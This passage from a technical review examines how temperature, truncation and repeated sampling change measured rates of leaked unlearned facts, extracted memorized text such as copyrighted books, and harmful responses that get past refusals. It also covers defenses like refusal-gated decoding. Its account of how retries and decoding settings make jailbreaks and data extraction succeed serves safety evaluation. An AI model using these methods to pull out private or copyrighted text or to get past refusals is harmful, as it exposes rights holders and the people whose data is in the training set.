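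Averages over questions can hide leaks that greedy decoding misses. For NPO, the leak rate was 19.0% under greedy decoding and averaged 20.5% under sampling. On the 81% of questions that did not leak under greedy decoding, sampled responses leaked 10.7% of the time. On the other 19%, the leak rate fell from 100% to 62.4%. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rates were close. A guarantee about every prompt would fail on many of the questions that passed the greedy test.

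Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. On TOFU, it stayed almost flat as k grew at top-p 0.2, even at temperature 1. Top-p 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has at least a 20% probability, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. Without truncation, leakage rose with k even at temperature 0.2. On MUSE-News, raising either temperature or top-p increased leakage, though top-p still had the larger effect.

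A flat curve can also come from a damaged model. On WMDP, the model trained with NPO scored 26% at every k, about what random guessing among four options would score. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time, and when they asked for free-form answers, it wrote gibberish.

### How one sampled token can release the rest

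Reisizadeh and colleagues traced the leaks to a single unlikely token. One MUSE-News question asks the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After "£", the unlearned model gave the digit 4 an average probability of 17.7%. Once the first digits had been generated, the probability of the next correct token rose to 64% and later to 86%. These averages come from only two leaking responses, but they illustrate how a model can retain almost all of an answer even when it is unlikely to begin it. Greedy decoding never chooses the unlikely first token, so it doesn't reveal the rest of the answer.

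Scholten and colleagues add a term to the training objective that makes the model more certain of its next token on questions whose answers it should forget, while preserving variety elsewhere. Sampled responses then stay close to the greedy response, which makes a greedy test more representative. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence passes a threshold. This temperature change is part of the decoding rule, so it gives no protection if someone runs the weights without it.

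RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under LEak@k metric, searches for leaks and trains against them. After an initial round of unlearning, the TOFU version draws 20 responses to each question in the forget set. It adds to the forget set any responses that reveal the answer, trains again, and repeats the cycle three times. The whole process took about two hours. The resulting model leaked on 4.1% of questions over 128 responses, and its score on the authors it was supposed to remember was slightly higher than the original model's.

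The TOFU result probably overstates how well the method generalizes, because RULE trained on the test questions. For MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated separate training questions, and the improvement was much smaller. The MUSE-News score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 128 responses, it was 0.68 with RULE, 0.79 with BLUR-NPO and 0.94 with NPO. The score on material the model should keep also fell, from 0.32 for the original model to 0.20.

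### Memorized text that greedy decoding misses

Research on memorized training text shows the same mechanism more precisely, because the target is a fixed string whose probability is easy to calculate. The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with a probability. It defines a passage as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability of reproducing it at least once in n independent draws is p or more.

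The calculation needs no sampling. The tester feeds the true passage through the model once, reads the probability of each correct token under the chosen decoding rule, and multiplies them to get the per-draw probability q. The number of draws required is then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In the paper's main example, Pythia 12B, an open model, ranks the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. It ranks the 37th correct token second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and never returns to the passage. Given the correct 37th token, the model ranks every later correct token first. Top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1 reproduces all 50 tokens with probability 16.2%. Reproducing them would take about six draws on average, and 14 draws would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

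Testing only the most likely response can miss much of the training data a model is able to reproduce. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited draws under top-k sampling, the rates would reach 9.04% and 16.07%. They would go no higher because top-k sampling, with k set to 40, cannot produce a passage containing a token outside the 40 most likely at that step.

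Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. A passage it reproduces may have only a moderate probability under sampling, so a user with few attempts may never see it. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing exceeds the greedy rate only after 17 draws. Model rankings can also differ between greedy decoding and sampling. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling for every number of draws that Hayes and colleagues compared.

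Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is a demanding standard for 50 tokens because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

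Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When prompted with text from the book, the model had at least a 1% probability of producing short passages that together covered 90.89% of it. Passages with at least a 50% probability covered 43.26%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, passages at the 1% threshold covered 0.38%. Cooper and colleagues also used a deterministic procedure to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. A deterministic test can be enough to reveal memorization this thorough.

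An exact match is a narrow test, since a copy with one changed comma fails it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also count continuations within five token edits of the original. The number of such continuations is enormous, and estimating a total probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 draws per passage. They instead use beam search of width 20 and add up the probabilities of the near-matches it returns. The search can miss some near-matches, so the sum may fall below the true total but never exceeds it. The search takes about as much computation as 20 draws.

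On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the test's strictness mattered about as much as its decoding rule.

| What counts as extraction | Greedy decoding | Top-k sampling, probability at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages met the 0.1% standard only when near-matches counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling. The near-matches often differed from the original only trivially, such as by a space after a dash, and in one such case they had a total probability of about 78%. A guarantee that the model can never output the exact text would be true for that passage, but it would give the copyright holder almost no protection.

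### Whether enough draws produce anything by chance

Plain sampling gives every finite response a positive probability, so a rare match may prove nothing about what a model has learned. Results from Reisizadeh and colleagues lend this objection some support. One MUSE-News question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model retrained from scratch without the article also gave 669 in its most revealing response out of 64. That model could not have remembered the article, but 669 is easy to guess because it is close to 666.

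On TOFU, the retrained model was not trained on the 20 authors, yet by guessing it gave a correct answer to 62.2% of the questions over 128 responses. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 points higher, and BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is lower. By this comparison, BLUR-NPO shows no leftover knowledge on average, although it may still have some on particular questions. RULE's 4.1% is so far below the retrained model's rate that forgetting alone cannot explain it, so RULE must also suppress correct answers.

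Greedy decoding can help detect leftover knowledge across a whole benchmark, even though it misses leaks on individual questions. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model leaked on 8.3% of questions and NPO on 19.0%, a gap of about 11 points. That is nearly as large as the gap over 128 responses and much larger than the 4-point gap for one sampled response.

Whether a response produced by chance violates a guarantee depends on what is guaranteed. A lucky guess doesn't show that a model still remembers training data it was supposed to forget, but instructions for a weapon violate a guarantee against producing them even if the model reached them by chance. Private data falls in between. A correct phone number among 63 wrong ones is of little use unless the user can check it, but Hayes and colleagues point out that phone and credit card numbers are often easy to verify.

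When it matters whether a model's output came from its training data, researchers can measure the effect of chance by running the same test on text the model has never seen. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. After 500,000 draws, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. Some of that gap could reflect a difference in how predictable office email and spam are.

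Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, matched the two sets more closely. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, greedy decoding matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the match rate for training passages. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than short ones, and most of the answers in the unlearning benchmarks are short.

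The unseen passages can also set the probability threshold. To limit false positives to 0.1% with 5,000 unseen passages, the tester ranks them by probability and counts a training passage as memorized only if its probability exceeds the fifth-highest. The limit holds if the training and unseen passages are comparable. The threshold depends heavily on length. In one comparison, it was 95% for a 10-token continuation and about one in 110,000 for a 50-token continuation.

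For books, the same researchers compared each title with a later one by the same author, after removing quotations from older works that the model might have seen. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage in each later book ranged from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These probabilities are far higher than the 10⁻²²⁵ chance of producing a given passage by picking 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, but they are still far too low for guesses at unseen prose to explain passages that appear once in a thousand draws. The 0.1% threshold in the 2025 book study was therefore extremely cautious.

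This method separates what a model has memorized from what it is likely to output. By the matched threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 draws per passage would extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Passages near the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ draws, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand draws per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of draws.

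Those attempt counts assume top-k sampling at temperature 1, and another decoding rule can need far fewer attempts. The 2025 book study notes that a single deterministic attempt can often extract a near-copy of a passage whose exact text has a probability of about 0.1% and would take about a thousand draws to produce by sampling. The definition of extractable memorization allows for this by also counting text that another decoding procedure can produce with comparable effort.

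## How temperature changes the probability of rare responses

A response that almost never appears at one temperature can be common at another. Softmax makes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits, and temperature divides that difference by T:

p_T(v) / p_T(u) = exp((z(v) − z(u))/T) = (p(v) / p(u))^(1/T).

Temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities at temperature 1 to the power 1/T. In the rainbow sentence from Nguyen and colleagues, "light" is about 76 times as probable as "sunlight" at temperature 1 (98.3% against 1.3%). At temperature 3, the ratio falls to about 4.2 (34.4% against 8.1%), which matches the cube root of 76.

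Suppose only two tokens are possible at the first step, and the one with probability 0.001 at temperature 1 begins a violation. Its odds are 1 to 999. At temperature 2 the odds become 1 to about 31.6, a probability of about 0.031. At temperature 0.5 they become 1 to about 998,000, a probability of roughly one in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 responses at temperature 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the violation, while a user who draws 1,000 at temperature 2 should see it about 31 times.

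The effect on a whole response also depends on what comes after the unlikely token. If any continuation counts as a violation, temperature 2 makes the violation about 31 times as probable as temperature 1 does. But suppose 100 specific tokens must follow, each with a probability of 99.9% and only one alternative. Temperature 2 lowers each probability to 96.9%, so the chance of getting all 100 falls from 90% to 4.4%, and the whole response is only about 1.5 times as probable as at temperature 1. Someone who controls the decoding rule can avoid this loss by raising the temperature for the first token alone.

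### Why high temperatures produce nonsense

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each step. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.999, and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.001 equally, so each has a probability of one in 50 million. At temperature 2, each of them is about 1/7,070 as probable as the sensible token, but together they are about seven times as probable, with a combined probability of 88%.

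In general, if m equally likely tokens share a total probability r and one token has the rest, the odds of drawing one of the m are

m^(1 − 1/T) × (r / (1 − r))^(1/T).

The second factor is the odds rule for a single alternative. The first factor grows with the number of alternatives when T is above 1.

| Temperature | One alternative with 0.1% | 50,000 alternatives sharing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 billion |
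| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 99.3% |

These probabilities apply at every step, so text breaks down quickly. If every step looked like the 50,000-token case, a run of 20 tokens would contain no unlikely tokens 98% of the time at temperature 1, but only about 0.2% at temperature 1.5.

Real distributions behave similarly. For the rainbow sentence, Nguyen and colleagues list the six most probable next words, and all other tokens together hold about 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1 and about 46% at temperature 3. The researchers also tested Mistral 7B, an open model, on grade-school mathematics problems that require written working. Without truncation, it solved 29.6% of them at temperature 0.7, 17.5% at 1.0 and none at 1.5.

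### How truncation makes high temperatures usable

Top-p sampling excludes few unlikely tokens when a high temperature has flattened the distribution. In the 50,000-token example at temperature 2, the sensible token has only 12% of the probability, so top-p 0.9 must keep about 44,000 of the unlikely tokens to reach 90%. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that this makes text sampled with top-p significantly less coherent at high temperatures.

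Min-p compares each token with the most probable one instead, so the number of unlikely tokens makes no difference. With a base value of 0.05, it removes all 50,000, since each is far less than a twentieth as probable as the top token. On the mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p.

However, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the evidence for min-p and found no general advantage in quality or diversity. Min-p came out ahead in the human ratings only at temperatures of 2 or 3, where its text scored lower than text that people could get at a lower temperature. Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this criticism, because even with min-p the model solved only 6.2% of the problems at temperature 2, compared with 30.9% at temperature 1.

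For a guarantee, min-p has a further complication. If the software applies temperature first, min-p with base value b keeps a token when

(p(v) / p(top))^(1/T) ≥ b, which is the same as p(v) / p(top) ≥ b^T.

With b = 0.05, a token must be at least 1/20 as probable as the top token in the raw distribution to be kept at temperature 1, but only 1/400 as probable at temperature 2 and 1/8,000 at temperature 3. The set of tokens that can be sampled therefore grows with temperature. In the two-token example, the violation has zero probability until the temperature reaches about 2.3, when its probability jumps to 4.8%. If the software truncates before it applies temperature, as llama.cpp does by default, the cut-off stays at 1/20 and the violation is impossible at every temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the min-p researchers changed this order between their two human studies.

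### When a lower temperature is less safe

Lowering the temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, so it helps only if the most likely tokens are safe. Suppose the token that begins a violation has a probability of 60% and the safe one has 40%. The violating token's probability rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. Temperature 2 lowers its probability to 55%. Tests of real models can show the opposite pattern. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) found that with more random decoding, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded more often and the harmful answers were more severe.

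As temperature increases, the probability of a violation can also rise and then fall. Suppose the first token has an 89.9% chance of beginning a refusal and a 10% chance of beginning a harmful answer, with the remaining 0.1% spread across 50,000 junk tokens.

| Temperature | Refusal | Harmful answer | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 72.5% | 15.1% | 12.4% |
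| 2 | 11.4% | 3.8% | 84.8% |

Raising the temperature makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal, but it makes junk more likely relative to both. The probability of the harmful answer peaks near temperature 1.4. A tester who compared only temperatures 1 and 2 would find fewer harmful answers at 2 and might conclude that a higher temperature makes the model safer. Adding min-p 0.05 at temperature 2 removes the junk and raises the probability of the harmful answer from 3.8% to 25%, because truncation at high temperature makes coherent text more likely, including coherent harmful text.

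### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

Temperature normally acts on one token at a time. Another decoding rule raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T and then rescales once over all responses, which gives the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that ordinary low-temperature sampling draws from this distribution.

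In the original two-branch example, branch A (probability 0.6) splits into ten harmless responses with probability 0.06 each, and branch B (probability 0.4) leads only to the violation. One of the two rules raises the probability of the violation, and the other lowers it.

| Temperature | Violation, token by token | Violation, whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 81.6% |
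| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 20.5% |

At temperature 0.5, the token-by-token rule squares the first-step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives A a weight of 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16. The whole-response rule squares the probability of each complete response. A's 0.6 is split evenly among ten responses, so each has a probability of 0.06 and a weight of 0.0036. Together they have a weight of 0.036, compared with 0.16 for B. Karan and Du explain that, in general, ordinary temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token and then raises the sum to a power, while the power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power before adding. The power distribution therefore gives more weight than ordinary low temperature to tokens that lead to a few very likely responses, and less to tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

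*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the exact relationship. Token-by-token temperature gives a response y the probability

p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_L),

where Z_t is the sum, over all possible tokens at step t, of their probabilities raised to the power 1/T. The power distribution divides by one constant for every response. The two rules agree only if the product of the Z terms is the same for every response, and in most models it depends on the path. In the example at temperature 0.5, the product is 0.52 for B and 0.052 for each A response, so the token-by-token rule makes each A response ten times as probable, relative to B, as the power distribution does.

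The rules also differ as T approaches 0. Ordinary temperature approaches greedy decoding, which never produces the violation in this example, while the power distribution puts nearly all its probability on the most probable complete response, which is the violation.

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for a real model, because it requires a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random position in a draft, regenerating everything after that position, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability under the model. They use this method to improve answers to mathematics, coding and science questions without additional training, and report that it nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) develops a faster approximation. As these methods become practical, the violation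 in the example could have a probability of either 31% or 82% under a guarantee that specifies only "temperature 0.5".

### What happens to refusals as temperature rises

Larsen's December 2025 study, *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Larsen switched off truncation and limited responses to 512 tokens. The main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged all 70,080 responses as a check.

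Each model gave more than one kind of decision on some prompts across the 20 configurations, from 18.4% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B, according to Haiku's labels. Decisions became less consistent as temperature rose. The prompts with the least consistent decisions were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, while models tended to refuse prompts with words like "bomb" or "hack" more consistently.

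Compliance did not rise steadily with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 5.9% over all configurations but was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature were less coherent and so failed to engage with the request. The table with junk tokens shows how that can happen, but there the probability of the harmful answer starts to fall only well above temperature 1. A real model could reach that point at a lower temperature, since a long response gives junk tokens many chances to appear.

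Judge error may also have contributed to the drop in compliance. On the same 35,040 responses from two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955 (5.6%) as compliance and Haiku labeled 2,915 (8.3%), including 940 that the Llama judge had labeled as refusals. The gap between the judges is almost as large as the drop in compliance. If the Llama judge missed more compliance in the looser wording of high-temperature responses, the measured rate could fall even if the true rate did not. The comparison pools all temperatures, so it cannot show whether this happened.

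An average can also stay level while the risk spreads to more prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of a harmful response to each of 100 malicious prompts at several temperatures. The average for a single response was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts became much more varied. Suppose one of ten prompts always produces a violation at low temperature and the others never do. If every prompt produces a violation 10% of the time at a higher temperature, the average is still 10%, but a guarantee that a given prompt never produces a violation now fails for all ten prompts instead of one.

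A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply more often at higher temperatures. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce PreSafe, a method that trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its written working. They varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate generally rose as each setting increased, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, it rose sharply for both models above temperature 0.8.

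The main PreSafe results use temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, below the point where that rise begins. At those settings, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 18.8% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 64.4% before training. The improvement is large, but the 18.8% figure would mislead someone who runs the model at temperature 1. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because Chen and colleagues plotted it using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When they compared judges, about 23% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini labeled as successful attacks were unsuccessful according to the combined judgment of four models.

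### Keeping greedy refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how many refusals under greedy decoding persist under sampling and proposed a way to preserve them. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models labeled the responses by majority vote, and a separate detector flagged incoherent text.

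At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled responses were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The rest included coherent non-refusals and incoherent text. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, at least one response in ten was a coherent non-refusal.

Not all of these non-refusals are violations, because the models also refused some harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues report that coherent non-refusals made up 4.3% of the samples at temperature 1 and 6.2% at temperature 2. The true rates may be higher. Three of the researchers labeled 50 responses, and their majority label differed from the judges' on five, all of them non-refusals that the judges had counted as refusals.

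Every model in the study used truncation, so the results reflect both truncation and temperature. In a pilot with the usual top-p of 0.9, the detector flagged 70.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues therefore switched that model to p-less sampling, a truncation method that adapts to the distribution and has no cut-off for the user to set.

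Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, uses a short greedy test to choose between two decoding rules:

1. The system starts a greedy response and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases.
2. If the opening stops matching every phrase on the list, the system discards the greedy text and samples a new response at the high temperature.
3. If the opening keeps matching, the system finishes the greedy response and returns it.

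An opening such as "I" still matches, because it could become "I cannot help". The test is usually quick because models refuse in predictable ways. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals to harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". On prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the test increased the typical response time by only 2.2% to 4.3%.

The gate raised the average share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that were still refused at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. Its effect was larger over ten responses, because the gate returns the same refusal each time it catches a prompt.

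| Model | Temperature 1, no gate | Temperature 2, no gate | Temperature 2, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

Each figure is the share of prompts the model refused under greedy decoding that received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses. For every model, the gated system at temperature 2 did better than ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

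Most of the remaining failures come from refusals that the list misses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate sent 20.3% of the prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding on to sampling, and about a fifth of the resulting responses were not refusals. Many of the missed refusals opened by changing the subject or objecting to the request instead of using a standard phrase.

When the gate discards the greedy text, the new response provably has exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling from the original prompt. The gate's protection of refusals has not been proved, and Howard and colleagues call it "empirical rather than a formal guarantee". It depends on the phrase list, the judges who measured it, and greedy decoding giving the same output each time, which does not always happen in real software.

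The gate also preserves only the refusals that the model already gives under greedy decoding. On the WildJailbreak prompts that call for a refusal, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7% under greedy decoding, 71.9% when sampled at temperature 2, and 75.7% with the gate. The gated rate can be higher than the greedy rate because the model sometimes refuses a prompt when sampled that it answers under greedy decoding. About a quarter of these prompts did not get a coherent refusal under any of the three rules.

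## How repeated sampling makes rare responses likely

A higher temperature can make a rare response more likely on each draw. Drawing more responses makes a rare one more likely to appear at least once, even with the same decoding rule. This matters when attackers retry and when services answer millions of requests a day.

### The chance of at least one violation

If each response is a violation with probability p, then n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives the earlier formula for at least one violation, which also has a simple upper bound:

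1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The bound np is the sum of the probabilities of a violation on each of the n draws. It is never lower than the probability of at least one violation, because it counts a set of draws twice if the set contains two violations. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier violation, which has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | 1 draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 5,000 draws |
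|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At temperature 1, the bound np is 10% for 100 draws, close to the exact probability of 9.5%. For 1,000 draws it is 100%, well above the exact 63%, and for larger n it exceeds 100%, so it is no longer useful.

The product np is also the expected number of violations, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful output as 1. The expected number is one a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

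The formula also determines how strict a guarantee on single draws must be. To keep the chance of a violation below 1% over 1,000 draws, p must be no more than about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that p is this low for a single prompt, a tester who relies on plain sampling needs about 300,000 draws without a violation.

### Estimating the chance from a sample

Suppose a tester draws n responses to a prompt, finds c violations, and wants the chance of at least one violation in k draws. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard alternative, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that write code, is

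1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no violation. Each group is itself a fair sample of k draws, so the estimate is right on average. With one violation in ten draws and k = 5, half of the possible groups contain the violation, so the estimate is 50%. The observed rate of 10% would give 41%. Leak@k is the same kind of quantity when each response simply passes or fails.

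The estimator works only when k is no larger than n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is also very noisy near that limit. When k equals n, the estimate for one prompt is 0 if the sample contains no violations and 1 otherwise. If a violation has probability 0.001 and both k and n are 100, the true chance of at least one violation is 9.5%, but the estimate is 0 about nine times in ten and 1 the rest of the time. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but that doesn't help with a guarantee about a single prompt.

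Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of draws needed. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to write a response, that response counts one fiftieth as much. The method matched plain sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

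### Why the average over prompts is not enough

Benchmarks usually report an average rate over many prompts. Prompts with the same average can behave very differently under repeated sampling. Consider three sets of prompts, each with an average per-draw probability of 1%:

- Every prompt has a probability of exactly 1%.
- The probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a standard family for unknown probabilities, with parameters α = 0.5 and β = 49.5. About half of the prompts are below 0.5%, and about one in 40 is above 5%.
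- One prompt in a hundred always produces a violation, and the others never do.

The table shows the share of prompts with at least one violation.

| Draws per prompt | All alike | Beta(0.5, 49.5) | One in 100 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 1% |

A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish the three sets. For a given average violation rate, the share of prompts that produce at least one violation under repeated sampling is highest when all prompts have the same rate, because variation concentrates the violations on fewer prompts. Using the average in the at-least-one formula therefore overestimates how many prompts fail when rates vary.

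Angell and colleagues measured this growth directly. They took 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and drew 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1. They counted a response as harmful if a trained judge model scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with a harmful response in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
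| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of draws. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in the first draws, but to more after about 1,000 draws per query.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated draws just as violations do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one response for 63% of queries after 10,000 draws, even if the model never produces a violation. Olmo had 17.9% of its queries flagged, so if the judge's error rate were the same for every model, it could be no higher than about one in 50,000. Errors at that rate can't account for most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, although a judge may make more mistakes with one model's style of refusal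 than with another's.

### How variation between prompts produces a power law

On a single prompt, the chance of having seen no violation falls exponentially with the number of draws. Averaged over prompts that vary, it can fall much more slowly. Let S(n) be the share of prompts with no violation after n draws, and f(p) the density of per-draw probabilities across prompts. Then

S(n) = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

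For a Beta distribution, f(p) is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Multiplying by (1 − p)ⁿ only adds n to β, so the integral has an exact solution:

S(n) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + n) / Γ(α + β + n)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When n is large, the second bracket is approximately n^(−α), so S(n) falls as a power of n.

After n draws, most prompts with a failure probability p well above 1/n have failed and most of those well below 1/n have not, so the share with no failures is roughly the share with p below 1/n. Near zero, the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1), and integrating it from 0 to 1/n gives a share proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.5, ten times as many draws reduce this share by a factor of about 3.2. In the table, it falls from 22% after 1,000 draws to 7% after 10,000.

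Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this argument to explain an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, both for solving mathematics problems and for jailbreaking. When the average success rate is near 1, this negative logarithm is almost equal to S(n). They proved that a power law with exponent b appears if the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The slow decline comes entirely from prompts that rarely succeed on any one attempt.

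They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The success rate on each problem or prompt followed the exponential, and most of the distributions had the predicted shape near zero. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts. It therefore had no group of very resistant prompts, and its clean share fell faster than any power law.

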